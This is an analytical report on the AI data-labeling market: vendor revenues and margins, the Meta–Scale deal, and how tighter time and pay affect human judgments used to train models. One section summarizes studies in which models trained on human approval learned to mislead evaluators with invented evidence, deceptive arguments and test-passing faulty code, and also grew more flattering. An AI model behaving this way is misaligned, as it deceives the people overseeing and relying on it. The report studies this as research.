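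Meta's share purchase in June 2025 valued Scale at $29 billion, its last confirmed valuation, according to 新浪财经's *Meta投资的Scale AI聘请前Spotify首席财务官* (2026). Surge's value is less certain. *Edwin Chen's Surge AI Helps Tech Giants Pursue AGI* (Moreau, 2026) reports that Chen founded the company in 2020 without outside investors and owns 75% of it. When Surge first sought outside money in 2025, its reported target valuation was $15 billion, and later talk went as high as $30 billion.

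Mercor, Handshake AI and the smaller micro1 are expert marketplaces, which compete mainly on finding the right person. Mercor started as a hiring service and still gives applicants an AI interview of about 20 minutes, according to Sacra's *Mercor*, a profile from a firm that estimates private companies' finances. Handshake was a job site for students and graduates. Mercor also runs projects with managers and target times, so the line between a marketplace and a managed workforce is blurry.

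In November, Foody (2026) announced in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* that Mercor had raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. He also wrote that more than five million experts in its network were getting paid to train models. They can't all be working currently, because Mercor's daily payout of about $4 million, spread over five million people, would be 80 cents a day each.

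Prolific, a British company, runs a research panel that academics use to recruit people for surveys and experiments. AI developers can use it in much the same way. PYMNTS reports that experts now make up 30% of Prolific's participants. *Surge AI revenue, growth, and valuation* (Asplund, 2026) lists a profile that puts Prolific's revenue at $350 million a year.

Sellers of training environments build copies of workplace software in which an AI agent can attempt a task and receive a score. Deeptune made simulated versions of programs such as Slack and Salesforce (Human Resources Director, *When the people training AI are training themselves out of a job*, 2026), and Mercor bought it in July 2026. *Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) raises a possible conflict of interest, because Foody had personally invested in Deeptune before his company bought it. Surge also sells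 environments. Experts still have to write tasks and rubrics for these environments, but a developer can then run an agent through the same one thousands of times.

Forbes' *Inside Scale AI's Business After Meta's Bombshell $14 Billion Deal* (2026) gives Scale's latest full-year revenue. The table lists it beside the latest figures for the other companies.

| Vendor | Revenue | Period | Reported by |
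|---|---|---|---|
| Mercor | $3 billion | Annual rate, end of October 2026 | Sacra, an estimate |
| Surge AI | $1.4 billion | 2025 | Moreau |
| Handshake | Over $1 billion | Annual rate, April 2026 | Human Resources Director |
| Scale AI | Just under $1 billion | 2025 | Forbes |
| Prolific | $350 million | Annual rate, 2026 | Asplund |

The rows add up to about $6.8 billion, but that's only a rough guide to the size of the market. The total includes Scale's software business and leaves out smaller vendors and outsourcing companies such as Telus and GlobalLogic.

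An annual rate scales a recent month or so of sales up to a full year, so for a fast-growing company it is higher than the past year's actual sales. Sacra puts Mercor's annual rate at the end of 2025 at $760 million. The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* reports sales of $614 million for the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025. That makes the 2025 total about $361 million, less than half the annual rate.

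Outside estimates can also be far off. Sacra's *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus* put Scale's annual revenue rate at $1.5 billion at the end of 2024, while documents seen by Scale's investors showed revenue of $870 million for the year. The $3 billion figure for Mercor deserves some caution for the same reason, although the $2 billion rate reported for June makes it plausible.

### Where a dollar goes

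Mercor's finances are the best evidence of how a vendor divides its revenue. *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) summarizes the documents The Information obtained. Mercor pays about two-thirds of its revenue to contractors. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of the work, was about 27% in 2025 and 33% in the second quarter of 2026.

Daily payouts provide a check on this. Mercor paid contractors about $1.5 million a day in October 2025, or $548 million a year, which is 72% of the $760 million annual rate a couple of months later. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), a reprint of the New York Times report, gives a figure of $4 million a day, which is 73% of June's $2 billion rate. Both shares are a little above two-thirds, but Mercor was growing so quickly that a mismatch of a few weeks between the figures could explain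 the difference.

A gross margin g is easy to confuse with the markup m in the formula for the cost per accepted judgment. The margin is a share of what the developer pays, and the markup is a share of what the labeler earns. If contractor pay is the only direct cost, then

m = g / (1 − g)

Mercor's 27% margin was therefore a markup of about 37%, close to the 40% in the earlier example. The 33% margin is a markup of 49%. Mercor forecasts margins of 46% in 2027 and 56% in 2030, which would mean markups of 85% and 127%. For a labeler who earns $100 an hour, the developer would pay $227 an hour in 2030, up from $149 at the 33% margin.

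Part of the forecast rests on a change in what Mercor sells, so Mercor won't necessarily charge more for the same hour. A vendor that sells the same environment or ready-made dataset to four developers pays experts only once to build it, so its margin rises even if nobody's hourly pay changes.

Vendors don't publish how the rest of the dollar divides. The two-thirds counted as labelers' pay probably includes reviewers' pay, because many reviewers are also contractors. In the earlier example, labelers and reviewers together got 75 cents of each dollar, somewhat more than at Mercor.

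The vendor's third has to cover recruitment, managers, software and profit. Foody writes that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on employee salaries. Sacra counts over 400 employees at Mercor. If 400 of them earned an average of $200,000, salaries would cost $80 million a year and running AI models would cost $240 million. At June's sales rate, salaries would take 4 cents of each dollar and AI models 12 cents, leaving about 17 cents of the vendor's third for finding people, offices, legal costs and profit. The salary figure is a guess, but the estimate suggests that recruiting and managing experts with AI still costs a substantial amount.

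### Gross and net revenue

Mercor's headline figures are gross revenue, which counts everything its customers spend, including the 60% to 70% that Mercor pays to contractors. Net revenue excludes contractor pay, so an annual rate of $3 billion gross is only $0.9 billion to $1.2 billion net. Investors valued Mercor at $20 billion, which is nearly seven times its gross revenue, or about 20 times its net revenue.

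A vendor's revenue also depends on how it sells the work. Mercor typically charges a 30% fee for a direct placement, in which the customer hires the labeler. If that is 30% of pay, a labeler who earns $100 adds $30 to Mercor's revenue through a placement and about $149 through a managed project. A vendor's payments to labelers are therefore a better measure than its revenue of how much human judgment it supplies.

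### Paying by the item

A vendor can bill by the hour or by the item. According to Sacra, Scale charged 2 cents an image and 6 cents an annotation for its older image work, with discounts for customers who committed to a yearly volume. When labelers get faster, the vendor keeps the gain if it bills by the item, and the developer gets it if the vendor bills by the hour.

Charging per item is risky for a vendor when the work is long. Suppose it quotes $600 for a rubric, expecting an expert to spend four hours on it at $100 an hour. The vendor keeps $200, a margin of 33%. It keeps only $100 if the rubric takes five hours, and nothing if it takes six. A manager who can't raise the price without losing the customer may cut the target time instead, as Mercor's contractors described to Dzieza.

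### A dozen buyers

The Information reports that about 91% of Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that make the large general-purpose models. Sacra's *Surge AI* attributes Surge's growth mainly to around 12 leading AI developers. Buyers this large can bargain hard, and losing one can leave a vendor short of revenue. They can also do the work themselves. *Inside the revolt at Meta's Applied AI unit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Meta drafted its own engineers to label data in 2026, which infuriated many of them.

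Mercor's margin rose despite these pressures, and a rough calculation suggests that its customers also paid more for an hour of work. Mercor's reported average pay was $95 an hour in September 2025 and $110 in October 2026. Dividing by the share of the price left for contractors (73% in 2025, 67% in the second quarter of 2026) gives hourly prices of about $130 and $164. By this estimate, contractors got $15 of the extra $34 and Mercor got $19. The dates don't line up exactly, and some of Mercor's margin may come from products that use no new labor, so its share of the increase may be smaller. Still, having few buyers doesn't seem to have stopped prices from rising while those buyers all wanted the same scarce experts. It may have done more to weaken the bargaining position of generalists, whom vendors can replace easily.

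Customer concentration affects quality mostly through deadlines. A vendor with six large customers will probably accept a rushed job that a vendor with a hundred customers could turn down, and pass the tight deadline on to its labelers.

Mercor told investors that it expects to earn more from startups and large ordinary companies than from model makers by 2028, and its fundraising material listed Citi, Ramp and Blue Owl as clients. It also plans to open an office in Asia in 2027, partly to win business from Chinese developers, according to The Information's *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*. Mercor made these forecasts while it was raising money, and customers other than model makers still accounted for only 9% of its revenue in mid-2026.

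### Buying work that is hard to inspect

Suppose one vendor charges $160 per judgment and 95% of its work is usable, while another charges $120 and 60% is usable. Each usable judgment costs $168 from the first vendor and $200 from the second, so the first is the better buy. But the developer sees only the two prices before delivery, so the first vendor loses the contract unless it can prove that its work is better.

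Secrecy makes that proof harder, because a vendor can't show a new customer the rubrics it wrote for an old one, and there is no public record of what anyone paid. Vendors advertise their workers' credentials instead. 凤凰网 reports that Surge mentions lawyers who have argued before the Supreme Court and musicians with platinum records. Credentials are easier to check than judgments, but a good lawyer can still write a bad rubric when rushed.

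Credentials also may not describe who, or what, did the work. Vendors forbid labelers to use AI because the product is supposed to be the work of a human expert. The retail expert whose target time fell to three and a half hours turned off the tracking software and asked chatbots how to write a request that would defeat them. She then had another chatbot check whether the text sounded machine-written. Mercor has also dealt with manipulated bonus payments and suspected North Korean contractors, according to Forbes reporting that Sacra summarizes. Mercor said it recovered the fraudulent payments and that they cost customers nothing, but this does not address the quality of the work those contractors submitted.

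Developers can protect themselves against poor work by ordering small batches from several vendors and having their own experts inspect them. Inspection is cheap for chat answers, but for a task that takes a specialist seven hours, a proper inspection can cost nearly as much as the purchase, and work with errors the inspector misses is still counted as usable. Price competition is therefore likely to work best for short, easy material, where quality matters least.

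Labelers often work for several vendors. Amanda Brown, a biology professor in Texas, took jobs through both Mercor and Handshake, according to Human Resources Director. This overlap makes it easy for a developer to switch vendors, because the new one can recruit many of the same people. Sacra's *Meta's Scale stake triggers customer exodus* cites a description of labeling as a commodity service with low switching costs. Easy switching should lower vendors' margins and raise pay for people with rare skills.

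However, this overlap weakens the incentive to train workers. A vendor that spends $500 teaching a physician to write good rubrics may be improving its rivals' work, so it has a reason to spend less or to make the physician train unpaid. Overlap also means that a developer that checks quality by buying an independent opinion from a second vendor could in principle be paying the same person twice. Confidentiality rules would make that hard to notice.

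### Meta buys half of Scale

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a non-voting 49% stake in Scale and hired Scale's founder, Alexandr Wang, to run Meta's AI effort. Scale had been valued at $13.8 billion before the deal. Its business with other developers depended on their trust, because a labeling vendor sees its customers' unreleased model outputs, safety data, rubrics and plans. After the deal, a competitor of those customers owned nearly half of Scale.

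Google, which Sacra describes as Scale's largest customer, had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025, equal to 23% of Scale's 2024 revenue. Reuters reported that Google planned to leave. OpenAI confirmed that it was leaving too, but told Fortune that it had begun winding down the work before Scale's deal with Meta (*OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*, 2025). Scale had supplied a small fraction of OpenAI's data, and OpenAI wanted more specialized providers.

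Bloomberg's *Scale AI CEO Stresses Startup's Independence After Meta Deal* (2025) reports that Jason Droege, who took over from Wang, insisted that Meta would get no "preferential access". That may well have been true, but customers had no good way to verify it. Meta's shares carried no votes, but Wang, the founder, knew every customer's projects and now worked for Meta, which was also a customer.

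Scale's rivals picked up the work. Foody described a "huge influx of demand" from Scale's customers, according to TechRepublic's *Scale AI Lays Off Hundreds After $14.3B Meta Investment*, and Prolific said the disruption had helped several vendors, including Handshake and Surge. Scale cut 14% of its staff about a month after the deal.

Scale still had the best year in its history, with revenue rising from $870 million to just under $1 billion. But Fortune (2025) reported that before the deal, Scale had expected $2 billion. Part of the growth also came from a business other than data, building AI applications for companies and the US government. Droege said in September 2025 that each main line of business brought in several hundred million dollars, according to Axios' *Scale AI's Jason Droege* (2025). If applications brought in at least $200 million, data brought in less than $800 million.

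The Meta deal may account for only part of the shortfall. Google's $200 million explains about a fifth of the missing $1 billion. Scale's forecasts were also optimistic, as it had missed its 2024 target of $1 billion before the deal became public. Droege blamed the layoffs on expanding too fast. Around the time of the deal, Scale had also left confidential client material exposed, which gave customers a separate reason to worry.

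Surge is a useful comparison with Scale because it had the same kind of business but no such owner. If Sacra's figure of $1.2 billion for Surge's 2024 revenue is right, Surge grew about 17% in 2025, hardly faster than Scale. Mercor's annualized revenue, meanwhile, grew 22-fold. Losing its independence hurt Scale, but buyers were also moving from large managed workforces to specialists, so Scale would probably have missed its forecast anyway.

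It is unclear whether the customers left completely. According to Newsio's *Scale AI's life after Meta deal has been rocky* (2025), Scale's finance chief said in November 2025 that the company was "still in business with all our customers", though he declined to discuss any of them. Faisal still lists OpenAI and Google among the developers that Scale's data team serves. The customers named in 新浪财经's December 2026 report are Ernst & Young, the Mayo Clinic, the Defense Department and Meta.

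Scale seems to be prioritizing its applications business. *Scale AI names ex-Google Cloud COO Francis deSouza as CEO* (Dina, 2026) reports that Scale hired deSouza as chief executive in July 2026 and that its applications business was on course to overtake its data business within 18 months. In the first week of December, Scale laid off dozens of people from the team that serves AI developers, though it said it was still investing in that business.

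### Mercor loses Meta

In March 2026, attackers broke into Mercor through LiteLLM, open-source software that programs use to connect to AI models, and claimed to have taken four terabytes of data. Meta reportedly paused all its work with Mercor and had not resumed it by late July. Some contractors sued over their personal data.

Meta had been a substantial customer, with thousands of Mercor's contractors working on its Musen project in 2025. Yet Mercor's annual sales rate rose from $760 million at the end of 2025 to $2 billion in June, and its valuation doubled within about a year. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were still customers in July.

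Mercor may have suffered little from its breach because developers wanted experts so badly that losing one account made little visible difference. It may also have helped that Mercor could repair the problem, while Scale can't easily undo Meta's stake. Developers are still at risk, because when a few vendors serve all the leading labs, one weak piece of software at a vendor can expose the plans of several competitors at once.

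### Does labeling cost more than computing?

*Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*, by Zhu and Kang, estimates that developers spent about 3.1 times as much on labeling in 2024 as on the computing that trained leading models. The labeling figure is the combined revenue of vendors including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox, and the computing figure is the combined cost of training Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3, Mistral Large, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 2.

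The two totals cover different things. Vendor revenue includes work for governments and ordinary companies, and work on models outside the six. Google's Gemini isn't one of the six, for example, though Google was Scale's largest customer. But vendor revenue leaves out labeling that developers do in-house or buy from smaller firms.

The computing figure covers only the final training run of each model, leaving out experiments, failed runs and unreleased models, while the labeling figure includes the data bought for all of those. Zhu and Kang say plainly that they count only marginal costs for final runs, so this is a limit of the comparison more than a mistake. Because the labeling figure is 3.1 times the computing figure, computing would be the larger expense if the other runs together cost more than 2.1 times as much as the final ones. A company that experiments constantly could easily spend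 that much.

Zhu and Kang's estimate that labeling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024 can't be right for the whole market. Scale and Surge alone took in around $2 billion in 2024, so growth at that rate would put total spending in 2023 at about $23 million. Scale had been selling labeled data since 2016 and almost certainly earned more than that by itself. Zhu and Kang note that Mercor, which started from almost nothing, drives the figure, and they don't expect such growth to continue.

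Zhu and Kang also looked at two smaller projects. MiniMax-M1 used about $500,000 of computing and 140,000 training examples. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the computing. SkyRL-SQL used $360 of computing and 600 examples, which would cost $60,000 at the same price. They point out that labeling would still cost more than computing even if their labeling estimates were ten times too high.

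But the price per example could be off by more than that. For MiniMax-M1, the two costs would be equal if each example cost $3.57. Human judgments cost anywhere from well under a dollar to hundreds of dollars, so which cost is larger depends on what the examples were and whether people wrote them. A developer that can collect problems with known answers, or generate them with another model, may pay almost nothing.

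No comparable estimate seems to exist for 2026. The five vendors in the table now have combined revenue of about $6.8 billion a year, over three times what Scale and Surge earned in 2024. The ratio would still be 3.1 only if the final training runs of the leading models cost about $2.2 billion in total. Developers rarely publish those costs, so labeling could be anything from the main expense of a final model to a modest part of a much larger research budget.

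## What happens to judgments when time and pay are cut?

A developer that wants to spend less on human judgments can allow less time for each item, pay less per hour, hire less qualified people or review less of the work. The developer will see the savings on the next invoice but may never see the resulting errors, even if it measures how often two people who judge the same item give the same answer (the agreement rate).

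| Saving | Error it invites | Likely effect on the agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Less time per item | Labelers go by length, tone and formatting | May rise, because everyone uses the same cues |
| Lower pay | Careful people leave, and others hurry | Falls if they guess, but not if they share a shortcut |
| Less qualified people | Labelers miss faults that only a specialist would spot | May stay high, because they miss the same faults |
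| Less review | Bad judgments stay in the data | None |

In the earlier example, each usable judgment cost $200. If the developer drops review, it pays only the $140 for labor and keeps every judgment. The cost per accepted judgment falls by 30%, but a reviewer would have rejected one in five of them.

### Paying for what the buyer can see

A developer can see how fast labelers work and how often they agree, but not how carefully they read. In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analyzed this kind of problem with a model of an employee who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure.

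A small case shows how it works. A labeler divides her effort between speed (s) and checking (c). She earns p for each unit of speed. Nobody pays her for checking, but she takes pride in it, and each unit gives her satisfaction worth b. Her effort costs her s²/2 + c²/2 + k·s·c, where k measures how much harder each activity becomes when she does more of the other. Her best choice is

s = (p − k·b) / (1 − k²)  and  c = (b − k·p) / (1 − k²)

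With b = 1 and k = 0.5, a higher reward for speed has this effect:

| Reward for speed | Speed | Checking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 2.00 | 0 |

By the last row, the labeler has stopped checking, though she cares about it as much as she did in the first. Holmström and Milgrom concluded that an employer in this position can do better with a flat wage than with a bonus. Hourly pay is supposed to be a flat wage, but labelers describe target times that turn it back into pay for speed.

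Some buyers openly reward speed and add a quality check. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026), a test of AI agents on office work, describes how people were paid under such a scheme to do the same tasks by hand. Those whose work passed the check competed on daily scores that favored fast completion, and the top quarter earned 1.5 times the base salary. Anyone whose first attempt failed scored zero for that task. The scheme discourages the kinds of sloppy work that checkers look for, but not faults they don't notice.

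### Why agreement can reward the common mistake

Paying labelers to agree with each other can fail to reward careful work when a fault is easy to miss, even though careful people should reach the same answer. For example, the better-looking of two legal answers might rely on the wrong statute. Suppose careful readers always reject that answer, skimmers choose it 80% of the time, and a fifth of the other labelers are careful. A careful reader would then agree with a randomly chosen colleague 36% of the time, while a skimmer would agree 58% of the time. A careful reader who spots the fault but votes for the wrong answer anyway would agree 64% of the time.

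Careful reading produces more agreement with other labelers than skimming does only if more than 37.5% of them also read carefully, and even then it takes longer. A pool of labelers can therefore settle into either careful reading or skimming.

Tying pay to agreement helped in one early experiment on simpler questions. Boing Boing's *Social incentives vs economic incentives in crowdsourced work* (2011) summarizes Horton, Chen and Shaw's comparison of incentive schemes. People who lost money for disagreeing with others averaged almost half a correct answer more than the control group's 2.08. The Bayesian Truth Serum did about as well. It rewards answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted, which gives someone with an unpopular but correct answer a reason to report it.

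*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of ways to measure agreement, argues that agreement shows consistency but is weak evidence of correctness. It also warns that tight deadlines can raise agreement by pushing people toward superficial judgments. A developer that shortened its target times and saw agreement hold steady might wrongly conclude that the cut was harmless.

### Does better pay buy better judgments?

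The early experiments used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for short tasks. Mason and Watts found in 2009 that people who were offered more money did more tasks, but did them no better. The better-paid workers also thought their work was worth more, so the extra money didn't motivate them to take more care. Paying by quota produced better work for less money than an equivalent payment per item. Yin, Chen and Sun found in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets* (2013) that the size of a performance bonus by itself changed neither quality nor effort.

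Ho, Suri and colleagues (2015) got a more encouraging result in *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork*, where bonuses improved proofreading. They paid 1,000 people 50 cents each to proofread an article with 20 planted typos. Some got no bonus, some got an extra dollar regardless of performance, and some got the dollar only if they found 75% of the typos that other workers had found. People offered either bonus found about 1.3 more typos than people with no bonus. The conditional bonus cost an average of 47 cents per person, or 36 cents per extra typo, while the unconditional bonus cost 77 cents per extra typo.

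People also worked harder when they thought they might not be paid. Among workers offered no bonus, those who knew that finding one typo would guarantee their 50 cents found 1.5 fewer typos than those with no such guarantee.

A five-cent bonus did little. Larger bonuses did more, but the gains flattened out once the bonus was large. That flattening could explain the 2013 result, because the smallest bonus in that experiment was already four times the base pay.

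In two other tasks, bonuses made little or no difference. People copying handwriting were already 95% accurate. People transcribing heavily accented speech got only 75% of the words right, but a bonus didn't help them, presumably because listening harder didn't make the words any clearer. Ho and colleagues call a task effort-responsive if more effort produces better work. To test for this cheaply, they suggest running a small pilot at fixed pay and checking whether the people who take longer do better.

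By that test, comparing long legal answers is somewhat effort-responsive, since the slower lawyers in JudgmentBench chose the intended answer more often. A labeler with no legal training is more like the person struggling with the accent. Higher pay may attract someone who knows the law, but it won't help an untrained labeler recognize that a statute doesn't apply.

### Gold items and audits

A gold item is an item with a known answer, mixed into the work to check labelers. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested gold items on 90 people from Prolific. Each person chose the safer chatbot answer in nine pairs, two of which were gold items, and earned a bonus worth half the base pay if they got both gold items right. Half of the participants saw gold items that looked like ordinary pairs. The other half saw the same gold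 items with an added sentence telling them which answer to select.

People who passed the disguised gold items got 92.2% of the other pairs right, compared with 81.1% for those who failed. With the obvious version, the gap was smaller, at 90.3% and 83.3%. Gold items therefore help to identify careful labelers, but because everyone could earn the bonus, the experiment can't show that it made anyone more careful. Two gold items are also a weak test. If they were as hard as the other pairs, someone who gets 81% right would pass both about two times in three.

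Using two gold items in every nine raises the cost of the other seven by 29%. That adds a few cents for chat answers, but for GDPval tasks, grading a gold item costs another $86 each time, on top of the cost of establishing the right answer.

A developer can also have an expert re-judge a sample of each labeler's work. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, calculated how large the sample must be. In their model, a labeler judges a share η of items carefully and flips a coin on the rest. The labeler then agrees with the inspector at a rate of

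1/2 + η·c/2

where c is higher when the items are more clear-cut. If 90% of careful people would choose the same answer on each item, c is 0.64. A labeler who is careful 95% of the time agrees with the inspector on 80.4% of items, and one who is careful 80% of the time agrees on 75.6%. Telling the two apart with a 5% risk of error in each direction takes about 800 items. If only 70% of careful people would choose the same answer, the rates are 57.6% and 56.4%, and the sample has to be about 18,000.

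The researchers estimated that even an ideal test that uses the true preference probabilities would require 100 to 500 items per labeler on three of four real datasets. They point out that a company that could afford to have experts check that much could hire the experts to do the labeling.

One suggestion is to give labelers some items twice, because a careful person should usually make the same choice again, even on a close call. If careful labelers change their minds on 5% of repeats, about 220 repeats would separate the two labelers in the example. That is feasible for someone who judges 1,000 chat answers a week. If each comparison takes an hour, the repeats would take 220 hours, and a labeler would probably remember a long contract from the first time anyway.

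A bigger problem is that the model assumes careless answers are random. Someone who always picks the longer answer never contradicts herself, so she would pass as perfectly careful. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found that even the inconsistent answers in two datasets of human feedback leaned in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent labelers reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale.

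The form of the bonus also matters. A fixed bonus for passing a check gives labelers a reason to do just enough to pass. Liu and colleagues compared bonus schemes with an ideal one in which the developer could observe effort directly. By their formulas, checking 100 items instead of 25 cuts the shortfall from that ideal by a factor of about 2.4 with a pass-or-fail bonus, and by a factor of four with a bonus that rises steadily with measured quality.

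### When faults are rare

Paying for accuracy works badly when most answers are already right. In *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, Yin, Su and Li (2026) study labelers who receive an AI's suggested answer and can check it or submit it unread. In their simplest case, a labeler with effort e catches an AI error with probability e, at a personal cost of e²/2. If each correct answer earns a bonus R and the AI is wrong with probability p, the labeler gains most by choosing e = R·p.

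The developer needs a bonus of 5 to get half of the AI's errors caught if the AI is wrong one time in ten, and a bonus of 50 if it is wrong one time in a hundred. Full effort costs the labeler only 0.5. More complicated payment rules don't remove the problem. Ordinary gold items and pay for agreement don't either, because a labeler can nearly always satisfy both by accepting the AI's suggestion.

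One proposed solution is to plant wrong suggestions in a known share of items and pay a bonus only for catching them. If 5% of items have a planted suggestion and each catch pays 10, labelers again catch half of the errors, however accurate the AI normally is. The bonuses average 0.25 per item, compared with nearly 5 or 50 under the other scheme.

The same arithmetic should apply to any rare fault, including an occasional wrong statute in a legal answer that a person judges without AI help. Planted faults have to look natural, or labelers will learn to spot them and neglect everything else. In specialist work, an expert has to be paid to write them.

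### Confident answers and hurried readers

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested whether an answer's tone affects how many errors people notice. They told several models to answer either cautiously or with authority, and hid that instruction from the labelers who marked errors. The researchers then checked a subset of the answers themselves.

| Tone | Answers that labelers marked as factually wrong | Answers that researchers marked as factually wrong |
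|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

By the researchers' count, the authoritative answers were wrong about twice as often as the cautious ones, but labelers marked fewer than a third as many. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their counts could be biased. Cautious answers were often shorter, with fewer claims to get wrong. Still, labelers missed so many errors in the authoritative answers that bias in the researchers' counts probably can't explain the whole gap.

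The experiment had no time limit, but the labelers had reason to hurry because they earned 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked. Their median pay was over £13 an hour, so a typical pair took less than three minutes. In that time, they were supposed to look for seven kinds of error in both answers and check facts online.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested what happens to a model trained on imperfect approval. They trained small models either to answer questions about long passages and argue for each answer, or to write programs. People then judged outputs from before and after training, without knowing which was which.

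Thirty-five people hired through Upwork had three minutes for each question about a passage. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,800 words, which would take 15 minutes to read at an ordinary speed. Ten students had ten minutes for each program, and could run it and write their own tests.

| Task and training signal | Change in human approval | Wrong outputs that people accepted, before and after |
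|---|---|---|
| Passage questions, earlier judgments of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Passage questions, votes by chatbot users | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly improved, and for the model trained on users' votes it fell by 1.8 points, according to *The Policy Cliff* (2025), a theoretical paper that reuses the results. In the first row, people ended up misjudging 58.5% of the answers, which is worse than chance. The trained models argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the tests the students wrote.

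Low pay doesn't explain these errors. People earned $3 for each correct judgment of a passage question and $1.50 for each wrong one. They used the full three minutes they had for each question, so they earned between $30 and $60 an hour.

The study's time limits applied only to the people testing the models, so it did not test the effect of rushed training labels. In the first row, the judgments used for training came from people with no time limit, and the model still became more misleading. Nobody judged the same outputs with a longer limit, so the study also can't show how many errors came from the lack of time. It does show that the training signal matters, because when the researchers rewarded models for being correct instead, correctness improved and the wrong answers misled people far less often.

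These results come from dated models with about seven billion parameters, and nobody seems to have published a repeat on a model anywhere near the best of 2026. Stronger models would get far more of these questions right, but the remaining errors might be harder to catch.

*RLHS* (2025) varied when the judgment took place. It compared shopping assistants trained on customers' immediate reactions with assistants trained on ratings that took simulated outcomes into account. People rated the first kind 3.74 on average right after the conversation, but 2.65 once they knew how their purchase had turned out. The second kind scored 3.71 on that later rating. On average, customers were slightly worse off with the first kind and better off with the second.

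### How a small lean becomes a habit

Suppose hurried labelers compare pairs of equally good answers and choose the longer one 60% of the time. A Bradley–Terry reward model that best fits those choices scores the longer answer higher by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41 points. The language model therefore gets a higher reward for writing the longer answer.

Training doesn't preserve the 60–40 split. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, the ideal result is

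new odds = old odds × e^(score gap / β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. If the model wrote the longer version half of the time before training and β is 0.1, the odds rise from 1 to about 58, so it writes the longer version 98% of the time. Real training usually stops short of this ideal, and a developer can correct for length, but the formula shows how a slight preference among labelers can become a near-constant habit in the model.

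Flattery can develop in the same way when a user states a mistaken opinion and a labeler who has no time to check it slightly prefers the answer that agrees. Under the same assumptions, a 55–45 preference would raise the share of answers that agree with the user from 50% to 88%.

Random mistakes do less harm than a bias that labelers share. If labelers prefer the better answer 80% of the time but flip a coin on a fifth of the items, they choose it 74% of the time. The score gap between the two answers shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05 points but still favors the better one, and more data makes the estimate more precise. When labelers share a bias, more data makes the reward model reproduce that bias more consistently.

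Experiments have found both habits. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Singhal and colleagues in which a model trained on Stack Exchange votes wrote longer answers of lower quality, and another by Sharma and colleagues in which training for helpfulness increased flattery. *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that a model asked to reconsider treats the request as a sign that its first answer was wrong. The researchers attribute this to human feedback, which fits the pattern, but their evidence for the cause is less direct because they couldn't examine the model's internals.

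### What this means for commercial labeling

The pay experiments used tasks that take minutes and mostly recruited people without special qualifications. No public study seems to have randomly varied the pay or the time limit for lawyers or physicians judging long documents. Vendors don't publish their target times or how many errors get past review, so the claim that tight commercial budgets are making models worse is an inference.

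It is reasonable to infer that cutting time makes judgments worse, because a labeler can't check a source she has no time to open, and many labelers say their targets are too short. There is less reason to think that cutting pay does the same. An expert on $100 an hour may work carefully out of pride or fear of losing the project, and the Mechanical Turk results suggest that extra money does little once people are already trying hard. A pay cut could do more damage by changing who stays than by reducing effort. Tiredness might also matter, but *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) raises changes in a labeler's state as a possible source of bias without measuring their effect.

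A developer could test the effect of time by planting one known fault in each of 100 pairs of legal answers, then giving one group of lawyers 30 minutes per pair and another group 90. At $125 an hour, the labor would cost $25,000, far less than the largest developers spend on labeling. The sample would probably be large enough to reveal a drop from 80% to 60% in the share of faults caught. Some developers may already have run such tests, but they would have little reason to share the results with competitors.

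## How should a fixed budget for human judgments be divided?

A developer with $10,000 to spend on judgments has to decide how many people judge each item, whether to hire experts or generalists, and which items the experts see. Whether asking several cheap labelers and going with the majority is a good use of the money depends on why the labelers make mistakes.

### What a majority vote adds

Suppose each labeler picks the better of two answers 75% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three of a group get it right with probability 0.75³, or 42%, and exactly two of them do with probability 3 × 0.75² × 0.25, which is also 42%. The majority is therefore right 84% of the time. The same calculation for other groups gives:

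| Accuracy of one labeler | Majority of 3 | Majority of 5 | Majority of 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 35% | 32% | 25% |
| 60% | 65% | 68% | 75% |
| 75% | 84% | 90% | 97% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | nearly 100% |

Real labelers can gain much less from majority voting than independent labelers would. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind had people check whether AI-written sentences were factually accurate. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time. With about 5.5 ratings per sentence, the majority was right 80.6% of the time, which is worse than a majority of three independent labelers with the same individual accuracy should do.

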